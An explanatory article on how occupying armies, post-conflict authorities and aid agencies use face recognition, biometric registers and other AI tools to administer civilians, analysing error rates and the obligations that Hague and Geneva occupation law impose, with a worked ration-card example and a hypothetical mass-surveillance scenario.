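# AI in the administration of civilians under military occupation and after war

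## How armies, governments and aid agencies use AI to run a population after war

Wars leave many people under the control of an authority they did not choose, such as a foreign army, a United Nations mission, a rebel movement that has become the government, or an aid agency that runs a camp. That authority has to find out who the people are, decide who gets food or money, and keep order. For most of the twentieth century, clerks kept the records for this work in ledgers, ration books and card indexes. Much of the work now relies on databases, and a growing part relies on artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from examples how to recognise a face, rank households by need or translate a statement.

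### Registration, aid and policing

Registration comes first because rationing and policing both rely on its records. Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, a brief on how aid agencies identify people, describes the usual steps. A clerk records names, relatives and place of origin and looks at any papers the family still has. People who fled without papers can still register. Biometric enrolment follows, generally with fingerprints or iris scans and sometimes with the face. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the World Food Programme and the International Organization for Migration each run their own biometric system. At this stage the software is mainly used for deduplication, which means comparing each new registrant with everyone already on file so that nobody enrols twice. The person then receives a number and a card, and may have to be matched to the record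 repeatedly, at a food distribution, at the till of a camp supermarket with an iris reader, or once a month to keep a cash card active.

Aid agencies rarely have enough for everyone, so they have to choose who receives help. They have long done this by interviewing households, visiting homes and questioning neighbours. A statistical model can take the answers from such surveys and compute a targeting score, a number used to decide who receives aid. Any cutoff the agency sets will exclude some people entitled to help. Agencies can also look for fraud with link analysis (also called graph analysis), software that treats people, phones and bank accounts as points, joins any two that share something, and searches the resulting network for tight clusters. Ten registered people who all collect their money through one phone form a cluster, but they could be either ten false identities or an extended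 family sharing a phone.

Police forces and armies use the same tools on suspects. Face recognition compares people at a checkpoint or in front of a camera with a list of wanted people, and link analysis maps a suspect's contacts from calls, visits and shared addresses. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation, lists the Israeli government's tracking of Palestinians and the Chinese government's surveillance of Uyghurs among current uses of face recognition. It also mentions identifying refugee children who have lost their families, a use few would object to.

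Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help with all of this work. They translate interviews, complaints and intercepted messages, and they summarize long case files in a paragraph. This appeals to foreign administrations with too few interpreters. But a wrong translation reads as smoothly as a right one, and the officer who needed the translation cannot check it against the original.

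Aid agencies routinely use biometric matching. Caribou presents link analysis and machine-learned fraud scores mostly as tools they could adopt, and describes part of its own account as "informed speculation".

### Who rules, and under which rules

Three kinds of body do this work. An occupying power is a state whose army controls hostile territory without the consent of the territory's sovereign. It must follow occupation law, chiefly the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, and the International Court of Justice has held that human rights law also applies. A post-conflict authority governs after a war but is not necessarily an occupier. It may be a UN administration, a foreign force present by consent, or a new government, and it must follow human rights law and its own mandate or constitution. An aid agency has no legal power to govern, though in a camp it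 may control food, shelter and papers. It has committed itself to the humanitarian principles of humanity, neutrality, impartiality and independence, and it writes its own data rules.

Caribou points out that UN agencies are exempt from most data protection laws. A refugee who objects to what a UN agency does with an iris scan will therefore usually find that no national regulator has power over the agency.

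### How a match works

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a template, a string of numbers that represents that face. Engineers train the network on millions of photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The trained network can also produce templates for faces that were not in its training photographs. Fingerprint and iris systems work in broadly the same way.

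The software compares two photographs by scoring how similar their templates are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports that the photographs show the same person. It makes a false match when it reports two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose tests are a main benchmark for the field, stresses in Grother (2026), *Face Recognition*, that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. An agency that worries about fraud will set it high and turn away more people who are who they say they are. An army that worries about missing a suspect will set it low and stop more strangers. According to Caribou, refugees in Kakuma,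 a camp in Kenya, have complained repeatedly of false non-matches, saying that the system fails to recognise them and that their cash arrives late as a result.

### One face against one record, or against millions

Verification makes a single comparison (1:1). A woman presents her card at a food distribution and looks into the reader, and the software compares her with the one record she claims as hers. If the system has a false match rate of one in a million, an impostor with a stolen card will get through about once in a million attempts.

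Identification asks who somebody is, without any claim to start from, and so the software compares one person with every record in the database (1:N). Suppose an official searches one face against 3.5 million images at the same threshold. The software makes 3.5 million comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and returns on average about 3.5 wrong candidates. It does so even if the person is nowhere in the database. The chance that a search produces at least one wrong candidate is

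1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FMR is the false match rate and N the number of records. With these figures it comes to about 97%. For a small database the formula shrinks to N × FMR, so that with 35,000 records roughly one search in 29 would go wrong. Multiplication of this kind also governs deduplication, and short wanted lists that thousands of people pass every day.

The figure of 3.5 applies when an official searches a whole register at a threshold meant for checking cards, and it is a warning about thresholds more than a forecast for any product. Operators of large systems normally raise the threshold as the database grows, and Grother notes that some algorithms keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant whatever the size. The Federation of American Scientists reports a NIST test in which the best system searched 1.6 million police mugshots, gave a false identification in about one of every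 300 searches and missed about one true match in 2,000. That is about one false match in 530 million comparisons, so good identification is possible with good photographs.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which consistently found that as a database grows, the scores of the highest-ranking wrong people rise while the scores of the right people barely change. When the top candidate from a very large register is the wrong person, that candidate is therefore likely to closely resemble the person being searched for.

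According to Grother's summary of the research, software far outperforms people on the faces of strangers, especially when the people are tired, untrained, short of time or looking at a population they do not know. All four may be true of a young soldier at a checkpoint abroad, which may weaken the usual reassurance that a person checks the result. People still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and at ruling somebody out by a small feature that the software ignores. Ruling people out this way is useful at a checkpoint, but it takes a clear photograph and a few unhurried minutes.

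### How accurate the systems are now

NIST tests face recognition systems on large collections of photographs that the companies have never seen. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system in the results of 30 March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing pairs of mugshots at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Error rates have roughly halved every two years over recent decades. Grother tested ten algorithms on himself by adding his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching it with later pictures. The algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures that included one in full profile, but most of them failed on a few hard photographs.

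Conditions for facial recognition are worse in the field than in a police photo room. The system that was best at searching mugshots missed about one person in 30 when it had to match pictures from a kiosk with a database of visa photographs, about 18 times its miss rate on mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists considers that increase fairly typical, and the kiosk fairly easy compared with a surveillance camera.

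Face matching also becomes less reliable over time, especially for people enrolled when young. In a NIST test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a database of 1.6 million people, searches ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had enrolled in their early teens. Caribou puts the average length of displacement for refugees at 17 years. A register used throughout a long displacement needs new photographs of children as they grow, or searches will miss some of them.

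The differences between groups of people are larger and mainly affect false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that a false non-match usually comes from a bad photograph, because the light is too weak for dark skin or nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall or very short person. Better photography reduces these errors. False matches can occur even between two flawless portraits, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to everyone in a group, for instance when its training pictures included too few of them.

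The Federation of American Scientists calculated the size of the effect from NIST's March 2025 data. Averaged over the ten best systems, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. For the best system, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 among West African women over 65. At one in 50, searching even a small camp's register for an elderly woman would return many false matches.

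The direction of these differences is well established, but the exact ratios are less certain. The narrowest groups have the fewest photographs, so a ratio between two of them is noisy. Cameras and lighting also differ from country to country. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name counts as a false match even though the software was right, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading company said the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. However, NIST's photographs are mostly good, and there is some evidence that the gaps widen as photographs get worse.

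They also vary between algorithms. Grother shows that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data is one cause, and NIST (2019) had already found that the algorithms with the smallest gaps in searches were among the most accurate. An administration can therefore choose its supplier carefully and measure errors on the people it registers.

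It has particular reason to, because of who is in these databases. Grother gives an invented example of a database with 100,000 records. One group has 20,000 of the records and a false match rate of one in 100,000, the other has 80,000 and a rate of one in ten million, and there are no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches for people from each group then give 200 false results in the smaller group and eight in the larger one. According to NIST's page, the effect grows when both the database and the people searched come from the affected group. This is very often the case with refugee registers, where people from one region are searched against each other.

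### Why the setting differs from peacetime government

Governments at peace use the same software, and it fails there too. The Federation of American Scientists describes two cases from the United States. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after a face recognition system matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology for years to spot supposed shoplifters, until federal regulators barred it from doing so in its shops for five years. In these cases, though, a court could free Gatlin and a regulator could stop Rite Aid.

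People living under an occupying army, or in the first years after a war, often lack those remedies. They cannot vote the ruler out. The courts may be in ruins, or may be run by the army whose decision someone wants to challenge. The ruler or aid agency often controls the checkpoints and food warehouses, so anyone who refuses an iris scan may go without food. Agencies ask for consent, but Caribou quotes an earlier study of refugee identification that calls informed consent in such systems "largely aspirational, seldom meaningful". Errors also last longer, because the people affected may have nobody to complain to and no other source of food.

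War can also change who controls the data. When a front moves, a government falls or an army withdraws, a register made to pay or protect people can pass to the side they feared, as happened in Afghanistan in 2021. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) use iris scans for distributing food and cash in refugee camps as their worked example. They acknowledge that the scans cut fraud and may open aid to people who own no phone. But the scheme probably creates a new database of identifiers that a vulnerable population can never change, unlike a stolen card, which can be replaced. A simple code might do the job at less risk.

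### Syria's new identity cards

Syria is setting up a register of this kind. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's first announced biometric identity cards in May 2025, as part of an overhaul of the interior ministry. The same reform merged the police and public security bodies into one command for each province, according to North Press Agency's *Syrian Interim Government Announces Structural Overhaul of Interior Ministry*. By September 2026 the cards had become part of a wider programme of digital services and payments, according to Liang (2026), *Syria advances digital public infrastructure with civil service app, biometric IDs*. Later that month the interior minister, Anas Khattab, told the state news agency that the ministry had signed a contract with a large producer of identity cards. The first applications will be taken after the first quarter of 2027, according to Hadawe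 (2026), *Interior Ministry prepares launch of new personal ID cards*. Dedicated centres outside the civil affairs offices will collect personal data, biometrics and photographs.

*Administrative requirements*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes what returning Syrians faced in July 2025. They needed a passport or identity card to enter, those without one depended on a check against the civil registry at the border, and anyone who had lost a card could replace it only in person inside Syria. A working register would spare people a great deal of trouble, but the ministry that will hold it also commands the police. An officer checking a card at the border needs to compare one face with one record, while a police search for an unknown person needs the whole database. The centres that open in 2027 will collect the data for both uses.

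## What the Hague and Geneva rules require of an occupying power

The Syrian government is accountable for its new register under Syrian law and the human rights treaties Syria has joined. A foreign army that set up the same register in territory it had seized would also have to obey occupation law. The Hague Regulations set out how an occupying power must govern and what it may take. The Fourth Geneva Convention adds detailed protections for civilians, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) regards a great many of these as binding even on states that never ratified the Convention.

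Neither treaty mentions databases, so lawyers have to work out how the old duties apply to new tools. Their newest guide is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) Commentary on the Fourth Convention, updated in 2025 after five years of research and consultation, according to the ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith*. Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026) presents the Commentary largely as an attempt to close loopholes that armies have used for decades. The Commentary tends to favour civilians on disputed points, but it is not binding, so governments that have argued the other way may continue to do so.

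### When an occupation begins and ends

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, territory counts as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as that authority reaches. Lawyers call this effective control, though the phrase appears in no treaty. The German lawyer Michael Bothe, in a background paper for ICRC expert meetings on occupation, says it requires that the old government can no longer exercise its authority in the area and that the foreign army can replace it with its own.

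Both conditions are questions of fact, so an army that meets them is an occupier even if it calls itself a liberator or never proclaims an occupation. Bothe argues that an army also cannot escape an occupier's duties by declining to govern a place it is able to govern. The facts can also limit how much territory counts as occupied. In a 2005 judgment, the ICJ found that Ugandan troops in the Congo had displaced the local authorities in only one area.

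Gaza has been the hardest case. Israel pulled its army and settlers out in 2005 and has maintained that it no longer occupies the Strip. The Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* (2024) examines that claim under international law. One expert at the ICRC's meetings agreed with Israel, arguing that an occupier cannot carry out its duties without troops on the ground. Calling Israel an occupier would therefore in effect oblige it to send its army back in, the expert argued, which could greatly harm civilians.

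The opposing argument rests on the control Israel kept over Gaza's airspace and coast, most of its crossings, and its population registry. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2015 that nobody could issue or change a Palestinian identity card without Israeli approval. Egypt ran the crossing at Rafah, but only people with passports could use it, and only people on the registry could get a passport.

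The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* held that an occupier does not need to keep soldiers in the territory constantly, provided it can enforce its authority, for instance by sending them back within a reasonable time. If it withdraws but still exercises some of its authority in place of the local government, it keeps the duties that match that authority. The court found that Israel had kept control of Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and the buffer zone, so its duties there had shrunk but not ended. It added that this was even more true after 7 October 2023, although it did not examine Israel's conduct in the war that followed.

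Pearce's *A Binary in Crisis* explains why this functional approach attracted lawyers who disliked both alternatives. Full occupation would have implied that Israel had to keep order in streets it did not patrol. A finding of no occupation would have let a state that controlled the crossings disclaim the duties that go with them. In the Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026), Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor, sees two regimes in this approach: "Hague occupation", where troops hold the ground and every rule applies, and "Geneva occupation", where a rule applies only if the foreign power controls the activity that the rule governs. Kolb concedes that Geneva occupation makes it harder to know in advance which duties an army has. Some of the ICRC's experts had objected to it for a related reason. They thought occupation law had to apply as a whole, and feared that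 an army allowed to take on part of it would claim the powers without accepting the duties.

The functional approach matters for population registers because a state that withdraws its troops but still decides who is on the register, and so who gets an identity card, is exercising authority in place of the local government. The judges quoted the findings on Gaza's registry, though their own list of the powers Israel had kept does not name it. Their reasoning is harder to apply to an army that goes home with a copy of a register and no longer decides anything about the people in it, because holding the copy, though dangerous to those people, is hard to describe as governing them.

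### Foreign rule that is not occupation

In 1999 the Security Council put Kosovo and East Timor under United Nations missions with full legislative and executive power. The mission in Kosovo set up a central civil registry and issued identity cards, much as an occupier might. Kolb considers it settled by practice that administrations with a UN mandate follow the Council's resolution and not occupation law, which can still serve as a model for matters the resolution does not cover. Most of the experts at the ICRC's meetings had wanted the facts to decide whether occupation law applies, so that UN forces controlling territory without its government's consent would be occupying it. They thought the Council could set aside particular rules only by saying so expressly. Practice since 1999 supports Kolb, but the experts' view would give the inhabitants more protection, because a UN mandate may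 contain nothing as detailed as the Convention's rules on food, trials or detention.

Foreign troops who stay with the government's genuine consent are not occupiers either. Bothe excludes agreements obtained by coercion. Consent given during an occupation is particularly suspect, since the occupier may have installed the government that gives it. Several experts thought such consent could still end an occupation if authority was actually transferred, and one pointed to Iraq, where a government that began as something of a fiction acquired real authority over time. An agreement does not end an occupation if the foreign army keeps controlling the area as before. A Security Council mandate and an occupation can also exist together, as they did in Iraq under Resolution 1483 of 2003.

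Gaza now has a mixture of these arrangements. Security Council Resolution 2803, adopted on 17 November 2025, endorsed a Board of Peace, chaired by US President Donald Trump, as a transitional administration and authorised an International Stabilization Force to work with it until the end of 2027. A year later the force had not deployed. On 30 November 2026 the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Council that Hamas and Israel were both to blame for the delays (Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026). Israel's caretaker government had just approved what Free Malaysia Today's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026) describes as an initial pilot. On 3 December the American general in command said that up to 500 personnel would enter Gaza within 60 days and go to a part that the Israeli army controls (Cornwell, *US-backed peacekeeping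 force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*, 2026).

Israel's duties therefore continue for now. Its troops hold part of the Strip, which meets even the strict Hague test there. Elsewhere it still decides who may come and go. The Board has had to ask Israel to let future Gazan policemen travel to Egypt for training and return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*. The position of the Board and the force is less clear. The Council authorised them, but neither is a UN mission like the one in Kosovo. If their staff start registering people or running checkpoints, a Gazan with a complaint would look to the resolution under Kolb's approach, while the ICRC's experts would first ask who controls the area and whether anyone entitled to consent has done so.

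### Keeping registers

The central rule for any administration is Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. An occupier must do all it can to restore and ensure "public order and safety", while respecting the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". Only the French text is authentic, and it refers to public order and *civil life*, which is wider. The ICRC's experts took civil life to cover ordinary local social functions and transactions. People need records to marry, inherit, enrol a child in school or sell a field, so an occupier has to try to keep the civil registry working. The experts agreed that Article 43 requires effort but not success.

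Article 64 of the Fourth Convention limits the occupier's power to make law. Local penal laws stay in force, except where they threaten the occupier's security or obstruct the Convention. The occupier may add its own provisions only if they are essential to fulfil its duties under the Convention, maintain orderly government, or secure its forces and property. Most of the experts read the two articles together and applied the limits to all local law, including administrative regulations. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, also lists the population's wellbeing as a permitted purpose. A rule that makes it an offence to go without the occupier's identity card must pass these tests. Under Article 65 the occupier must also publish such a rule in the inhabitants' own language before it takes effect, and may not apply it retroactively.

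Article 50 of the Convention requires the occupier to facilitate the identification of children and the registration of their parentage, and forbids it to change their personal status. Each party to a conflict must also set up an official information bureau, with a special section to identify children whose identity is in doubt. Melnychenko reports in *Protection of children under occupation* that Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, has drawn attention to the updated Commentary on this article.

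Matching a lost child's face against photographs supplied by parents would directly serve Article 50. The article gives much weaker support to a database of every child's face, because most children's identities are not in doubt. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* reports that, according to the Commentary, the information bureaux should respect the principles common to modern data protection laws. A bureau needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, should collect no more than that purpose requires, and must keep the data secure.

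### Food, medicine and relief

Article 55 of the Fourth Geneva Convention obliges the occupier to ensure food and medical supplies for the population "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and to bring them in if local stocks run short. Article 56 sets a similar duty for hospitals, public health and the control of epidemics. These duties cover the whole population, with no exception for people who lack papers or have refused to register.

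When the territory is still short of supplies, Article 59 requires the occupier to agree to relief from other states or impartial organisations and to help it through. The international lawyer Kubo Mačák, writing for Globale Verantwortung, an Austrian alliance of aid organisations, calls this duty unconditional. The occupier may inspect consignments and fix routes, but it may not arbitrarily refuse, delay or obstruct relief. Under Article 60, outside relief does not release the occupier from its duty to feed people, and the occupier may divert the goods only in urgent need, for the population's benefit and with outside consent. Article 61 requires supervision of distribution by a Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after one side's interests, or, by agreement, by another neutral state or a body such as the ICRC. Article 62 lets individuals receive parcels sent to them unless imperative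 reasons of security prevent it.

States have hardly ever appointed Protecting Powers since 1949, so in practice aid agencies supervise the distribution of relief, or nobody does. The Convention allows checks on lorries and on whether goods reach people in need, but it assigns that supervision to a neutral party. An occupier that insists on running its own biometric check at the agencies' distribution points might say this ensures that food reaches the needy. But it would be doing a job that the Convention gives to a neutral party, and it would gain a list of the people who came for food.

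### Arrest, trial and internment

Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupier to take the measures of control and security that the war makes necessary, such as checkpoints and identity checks. Under Article 78, the most an occupier may do to a protected person for "imperative reasons of security" is order them to live in a particular place or intern them, which means detaining them without a criminal charge.

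Article 78 also requires a regular procedure, with a right of appeal that the occupier must decide with the least possible delay. If the decision stands, a competent body must review it periodically, if possible every six months. The occupier appoints this body, which need not be a court.

An army might use software to rank 10,000 men by how closely their calls and visits resemble those of known fighters, then intern the top 200. A high ranking may be a fair reason for an officer to look into a man's case, but it is weak grounds for claiming an imperative security reason to intern him, because it describes his resemblance to other people, and security measures must respect individual responsibility. He also has a right of appeal, and a board that sees only the same score, without the calls behind it or the software's error rate, cannot properly review the decision. The army would have to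 give the board the underlying evidence and let the man offer an innocent explanation, such as that he shares a phone with his brother.

People the occupier prosecutes have more protection. Article 71 forbids any sentence without a regular trial and requires written charges in a language the accused understands. A fluent but wrong translation by a language model does not meet that requirement. Article 72 adds the right to call witnesses, to choose a lawyer and to present the evidence the defence needs. According to Just Security, the Commentary suggests video links for witnesses who cannot attend. By the same logic, a defendant identified by a face search needs to know the match score, the threshold, the size of the database and the other people the search returned, since any of these could show that the match is weak.

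Article 73 grants a convicted person only the right of appeal that the court's own law provides. If that law provides none, the person may petition the competent authority of the occupying power instead.

Occupiers often leave these tasks to local police, contractors or the company that supplies the software. Article 29 makes the state responsible for how its agents treat protected persons, whether or not the agents are also personally liable. A state whose army hires a firm to run a checkpoint system is therefore responsible for how the firm treats people there. The article helps less when a company only sells software that soldiers then misuse, because the soldiers are clearly the state's agents but the company may not be.

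### Why consent is a poor basis for collecting data

Officials often ask people to sign a form or tick a box before collecting their biometrics, but in an occupation this consent carries little legal weight. Under Article 8 of the Fourth Convention, protected persons "may in no circumstances renounce" the rights it secures to them, in part or entirely. *Expert Opinion on the Non-Renunciation of Rights Under International Humanitarian Law* (Cerone, 2017) traces the rule to an ICRC draft that barred only renunciation under coercion. Norway's delegate objected that duress is extremely hard to prove, because the authority would claim that the person had chosen freely and the person, still under its control, might confirm it. The negotiators therefore made every renunciation void, though they knew that this would occasionally hurt the people it was meant to protect.

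Israel's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2005 to the army's "early warning" procedure, in which soldiers coming to arrest a suspect had a Palestinian neighbour go ahead and warn the people inside. The army relied on the neighbour's agreement, but the judges held that this made no difference, partly because the Convention did not permit a waiver and partly because nobody could tell free consent from subtle pressure. An iris scan is far less dangerous than walking up to a suspect's door, but free consent is just as hard to prove when the official asking for the scan also issues the travel permits.

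Article 8 only stops people from giving up what the Convention secures to them, so it does not make all data collection unlawful. If Articles 43 and 64 allow an occupier to keep a ration list, it may keep one whether or not people agree. If a scheme breaches the Convention, for instance by withholding food from people who refuse a scan, consent does not make it lawful. The occupier therefore cannot use consent as the legal basis in either case and has to show that the collection is necessary for one of the permitted purposes.

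The Convention contains no express right over personal data, so someone who hands over a fingerprint may not have renounced any right. Cerone's reading of Article 8 partly answers this objection. He argues that "rights" covers every obligation meant to benefit protected persons, including those that the text does not call rights, and the Israeli judgment supports him. The duty in Article 27 to respect protected persons is such an obligation, and it probably extends to their bodies and private lives. How much data collection Article 27 rules out depends on the privacy test in human rights law, but protected persons cannot waive whatever protection Article 27 gives them.

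The wishes of people under occupation still matter as evidence of what humane treatment requires. Cerone draws an example from the Convention on prisoners of war, which requires states to send prisoners home after the fighting. Some prisoners have refused to go because they feared persecution at home. The ICRC's older commentary allowed the detaining state to keep them, and Cerone treats a prisoner's refusal as evidence of what humane treatment required, without calling it a waiver of the right to return. Applied to data, this suggests that a refusal deserves more attention than an agreement. A woman's objection to a male soldier photographing her uncovered face helps show what respecting her involves, whereas her neighbour's silent cooperation proves very little.

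Cerone also allows consent a narrow role. The person must clearly benefit on balance, their choice must be free, informed and objectively verifiable, and the treaty rule must have more than one reasonable reading. A family that gives photographs to trace a missing son might meet these conditions, but a whole town queuing for flour could not, because nobody could verify that its people had chosen freely.

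Local authorities cannot waive the Fourth Geneva Convention's protection on their people's behalf either. Article 47 prevents the occupier from depriving protected persons of the Convention's benefits through changes to local institutions, agreements with local authorities, or annexation. The ICJ relied on this article in 2024 in holding that the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization could not reduce Israel's duties. The Lieber Institute's *Cross-Linkages between Non-Adverse Derogation and Non-Renunciation of Rights in Modern IHL* (2025) explains that states may make special agreements that add to people's rights but not ones that take rights away. If a mayor or ministry under occupation signs an agreement to share the civil register with the army, the army must still justify every use of the data.

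### How much an occupier may reform

Lawyers disagree about how far "necessity" allows an occupier to change local law. The narrow view starts from the premise that occupation is temporary and gives the occupier actual control but no title to the territory. The occupier should therefore leave the country's institutions much as it found them for the returning government. The ICJ endorsed this premise, citing the duty to respect local law, the ban in Article 54 of the Convention on altering the status of judges and officials, and the rule that an occupier merely administers public land.

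Most of the experts the ICRC convened in December 2008 nevertheless thought that Articles 43 and 64 together gave an occupier very broad authority. They described a modern occupier as a full administrator, with duties in almost every part of daily life. Some argued that it could change local laws whenever the population's welfare required it. In 1949 the negotiators had rejected a Mexican proposal to let occupiers repeal local laws that violated human rights, but one expert argued that human rights law was then in its infancy, and that an occupier today could be "absolutely prevented" from respecting a law that violates it.

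The American-led occupation of Iraq in 2003 and 2004 took the broad view much further by setting out to remake the country's political and economic institutions. Some lawyers argued that an occupier could legitimately remodel a collapsed or threatening state. Others at the ICRC's meetings warned against giving occupiers unlimited power. The ICRC had seen abuse both by occupiers who claimed sweeping powers and by those who used respect for local law as an excuse for doing nothing.

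The broad view is persuasive about individual laws, since few people would want an occupier to keep enforcing a law that bars an ethnic minority from school. It is much weaker as a general licence, because it would let the occupier judge what is good for people who cannot remove it from power. A sensible check is whether the returning government could undo the change. By that test, a new school timetable is harmless. A biometric register is harder to undo, because the returning government can switch off the server but cannot recover the copies that the occupier has made.

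Lawyers also dispute how the rules apply to long occupations. Neither treaty contains special rules for them, so many lawyers at the time of the ICRC's meetings wanted some. Israel's occupation of the West Bank had lasted more than 57 years when the ICJ gave its opinion, and any society changes in that time. Israel's Supreme Court accepted in a 1983 case about a road network that a long occupation could justify lasting investments for the benefit of the local population.

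Article 6 of the Convention, the only provision on duration, ends most of the Convention's rules one year after the general close of military operations, apart from a list that continues for as long as the occupier governs. The list includes Articles 8, 29, 47, 59, 64 and 71 to 73, among others, but not Articles 50, 55, 56 or 78. Read literally, Article 6 would let an occupier keep its power to legislate after that year while freeing it from its duties to identify children and feed people, and from the limits on internment. The ICJ rejected that result because the drafters had expected local authorities to be governing again within a year. It held that where they are not, the occupier's duties continue, and that the passage of time gives an occupier no additional powers.

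The disagreement over long occupations is smaller than it seems. An occupier in its fortieth year may have to replace a register that was adequate in its first, and Article 43 already allows this if civil life has come to depend on the change. In the ICJ's view, though, the occupier must justify each change by a need of that kind and cannot cite the length of its stay as the reason.

### An example: the ration card that needs a face

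Suppose an army occupies a province of two million people. The civil registry records births, marriages and deaths in paper ledgers, and families prove their identity with stamped booklets. The occupier scans the ledgers, enrols everyone by face and iris, and issues new cards. From 1 March, the old booklets are no longer valid, and nobody can draw rations without a new card and a successful biometric match.

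Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention limit an occupier's power to change local law. The occupier has to feed people, and it has a fair interest in stopping anyone from claiming twice. A ration list serves both purposes, and biometrics may be defensible if many people have lost their papers or if fraud is leaving others short. If the registry works, the occupier may not cancel the booklets, because doing so feeds nobody and is not essential to any aim it is allowed to pursue. If shelling has burned the ledgers, the occupier must help to rebuild them, and it may reasonably do so on computers. Local law still decides what counts as a marriage and who is a parent.

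After scanning paper registers, an occupier may not destroy them to save shelf space. Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to destroy public property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. The digital copies have less certain protection. The ICRC regards data as property under the same article, a view that Just Security considers reasonable but premature because states have said so little on the matter. Under Article 54, the registrars keep their status, and the occupier may not punish those who resign for reasons of conscience.

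*Children (Geneva 50).* A searchable copy of the ledgers could help to reunite families, which counts in the scheme's favour. But if the enrolment form offers only the occupier's nationality, or omits the father's name because he is fighting on the other side, the occupier is altering children's personal status.

*Food (Geneva 55).* Suppose 400,000 households each send one person to collect rations every month. If the face readers missed one person in 500, as the best system does with good photographs, they would turn away about 800 entitled households a month. An 18-fold increase, like the one NIST found with kiosk pictures, would raise that to about 14,400. The occupier could not plead a lack of means, because the food would already be in the warehouse. To comply with Article 55, it needs a clerk at every distribution point who is authorised to accept a booklet or a neighbour's word and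 hand over the food. People who refuse to enrol need the same alternative. Stopping a family's rations because one member refused the scan would also come close to collective punishment, which Article 33 forbids.

Under Articles 59 to 62 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, if an aid agency brings in part of the food, the occupier may inspect its lorries but may not delay its deliveries until the new cards are ready.

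*Agreements and contractors (Geneva 8, 29 and 47).* A consent box on the enrolment form or approval by the provincial council does not change any of the answers above. If a private company runs the readers for the occupier, the occupier is responsible when the company turns families away.

Suppose an intelligence officer asks to search the face images in a ration database for a man filmed near an ambush. The articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention on trial (71 to 73) and internment (78) do not forbid the search itself. They require that the man be able to read and contest any resulting charge, and that any internment order give reasons specific to him and allow an appeal. However, people who know that the ration database is also used for police searches may stop coming for food. Keeping the ration list away from the police would be the simplest way to protect the duty in Article 55 to ensure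 the population's food supply.

A lawful version of this scheme would add a ration list to the old papers, still feed people whom the reader rejects, and end when the occupation does. The army would hand the register to the returning government and delete its own copy. The handover follows from the temporary nature of occupation, but no article in either treaty expressly requires the deletion. When the negotiators met in 1949, a departing army could leave a ledger behind or take it, and copying the records of two million people would have taken clerks months.

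## A legal test case: collecting data on everyone in an occupied territory

The army in the ration-card example had a civilian reason for its register. An army that registers people purely for security is a harder case. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of hypothetical cases for lawyers, added such a case in September 2025 as Scenario 35. NATO's cyber defence centre, the University of Exeter, the ICRC and three other institutions produce the Toolkit. Tatjana Grote wrote the scenario, and Laurie Blank and Massimo Marelli reviewed it. Grote's analysis is not legally binding, but it applies both occupation law and human rights law to one set of facts.

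### The invented facts

ComplexDiscovery's *Data collection in occupied territory* describes a scenario in which a war of several months leaves State A occupying part of its neighbour, State B. State A reroutes the territory's internet traffic through servers belonging to a state-owned telecom company at home. These servers capture, screen and store every message, online call and browsing history. Soldiers on patrol have orders to identify as many residents as they can. They go from door to door with a phone app that feeds a central database, and an algorithm uses the data to give every inhabitant a security score. Almost every day, soldiers also stop residents at checkpoints, photograph them and ask about their work, relatives, politics, religion and sexual orientation. In the most heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, people go out and visit their families less.

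State A calls all of this "necessary security measures". But insurgent activity has not dropped much, and some of State A's own security officials doubt that the programme helps. According to a leaked internal note, the questioning is meant to make every resident "pay the price" for what the insurgents do.

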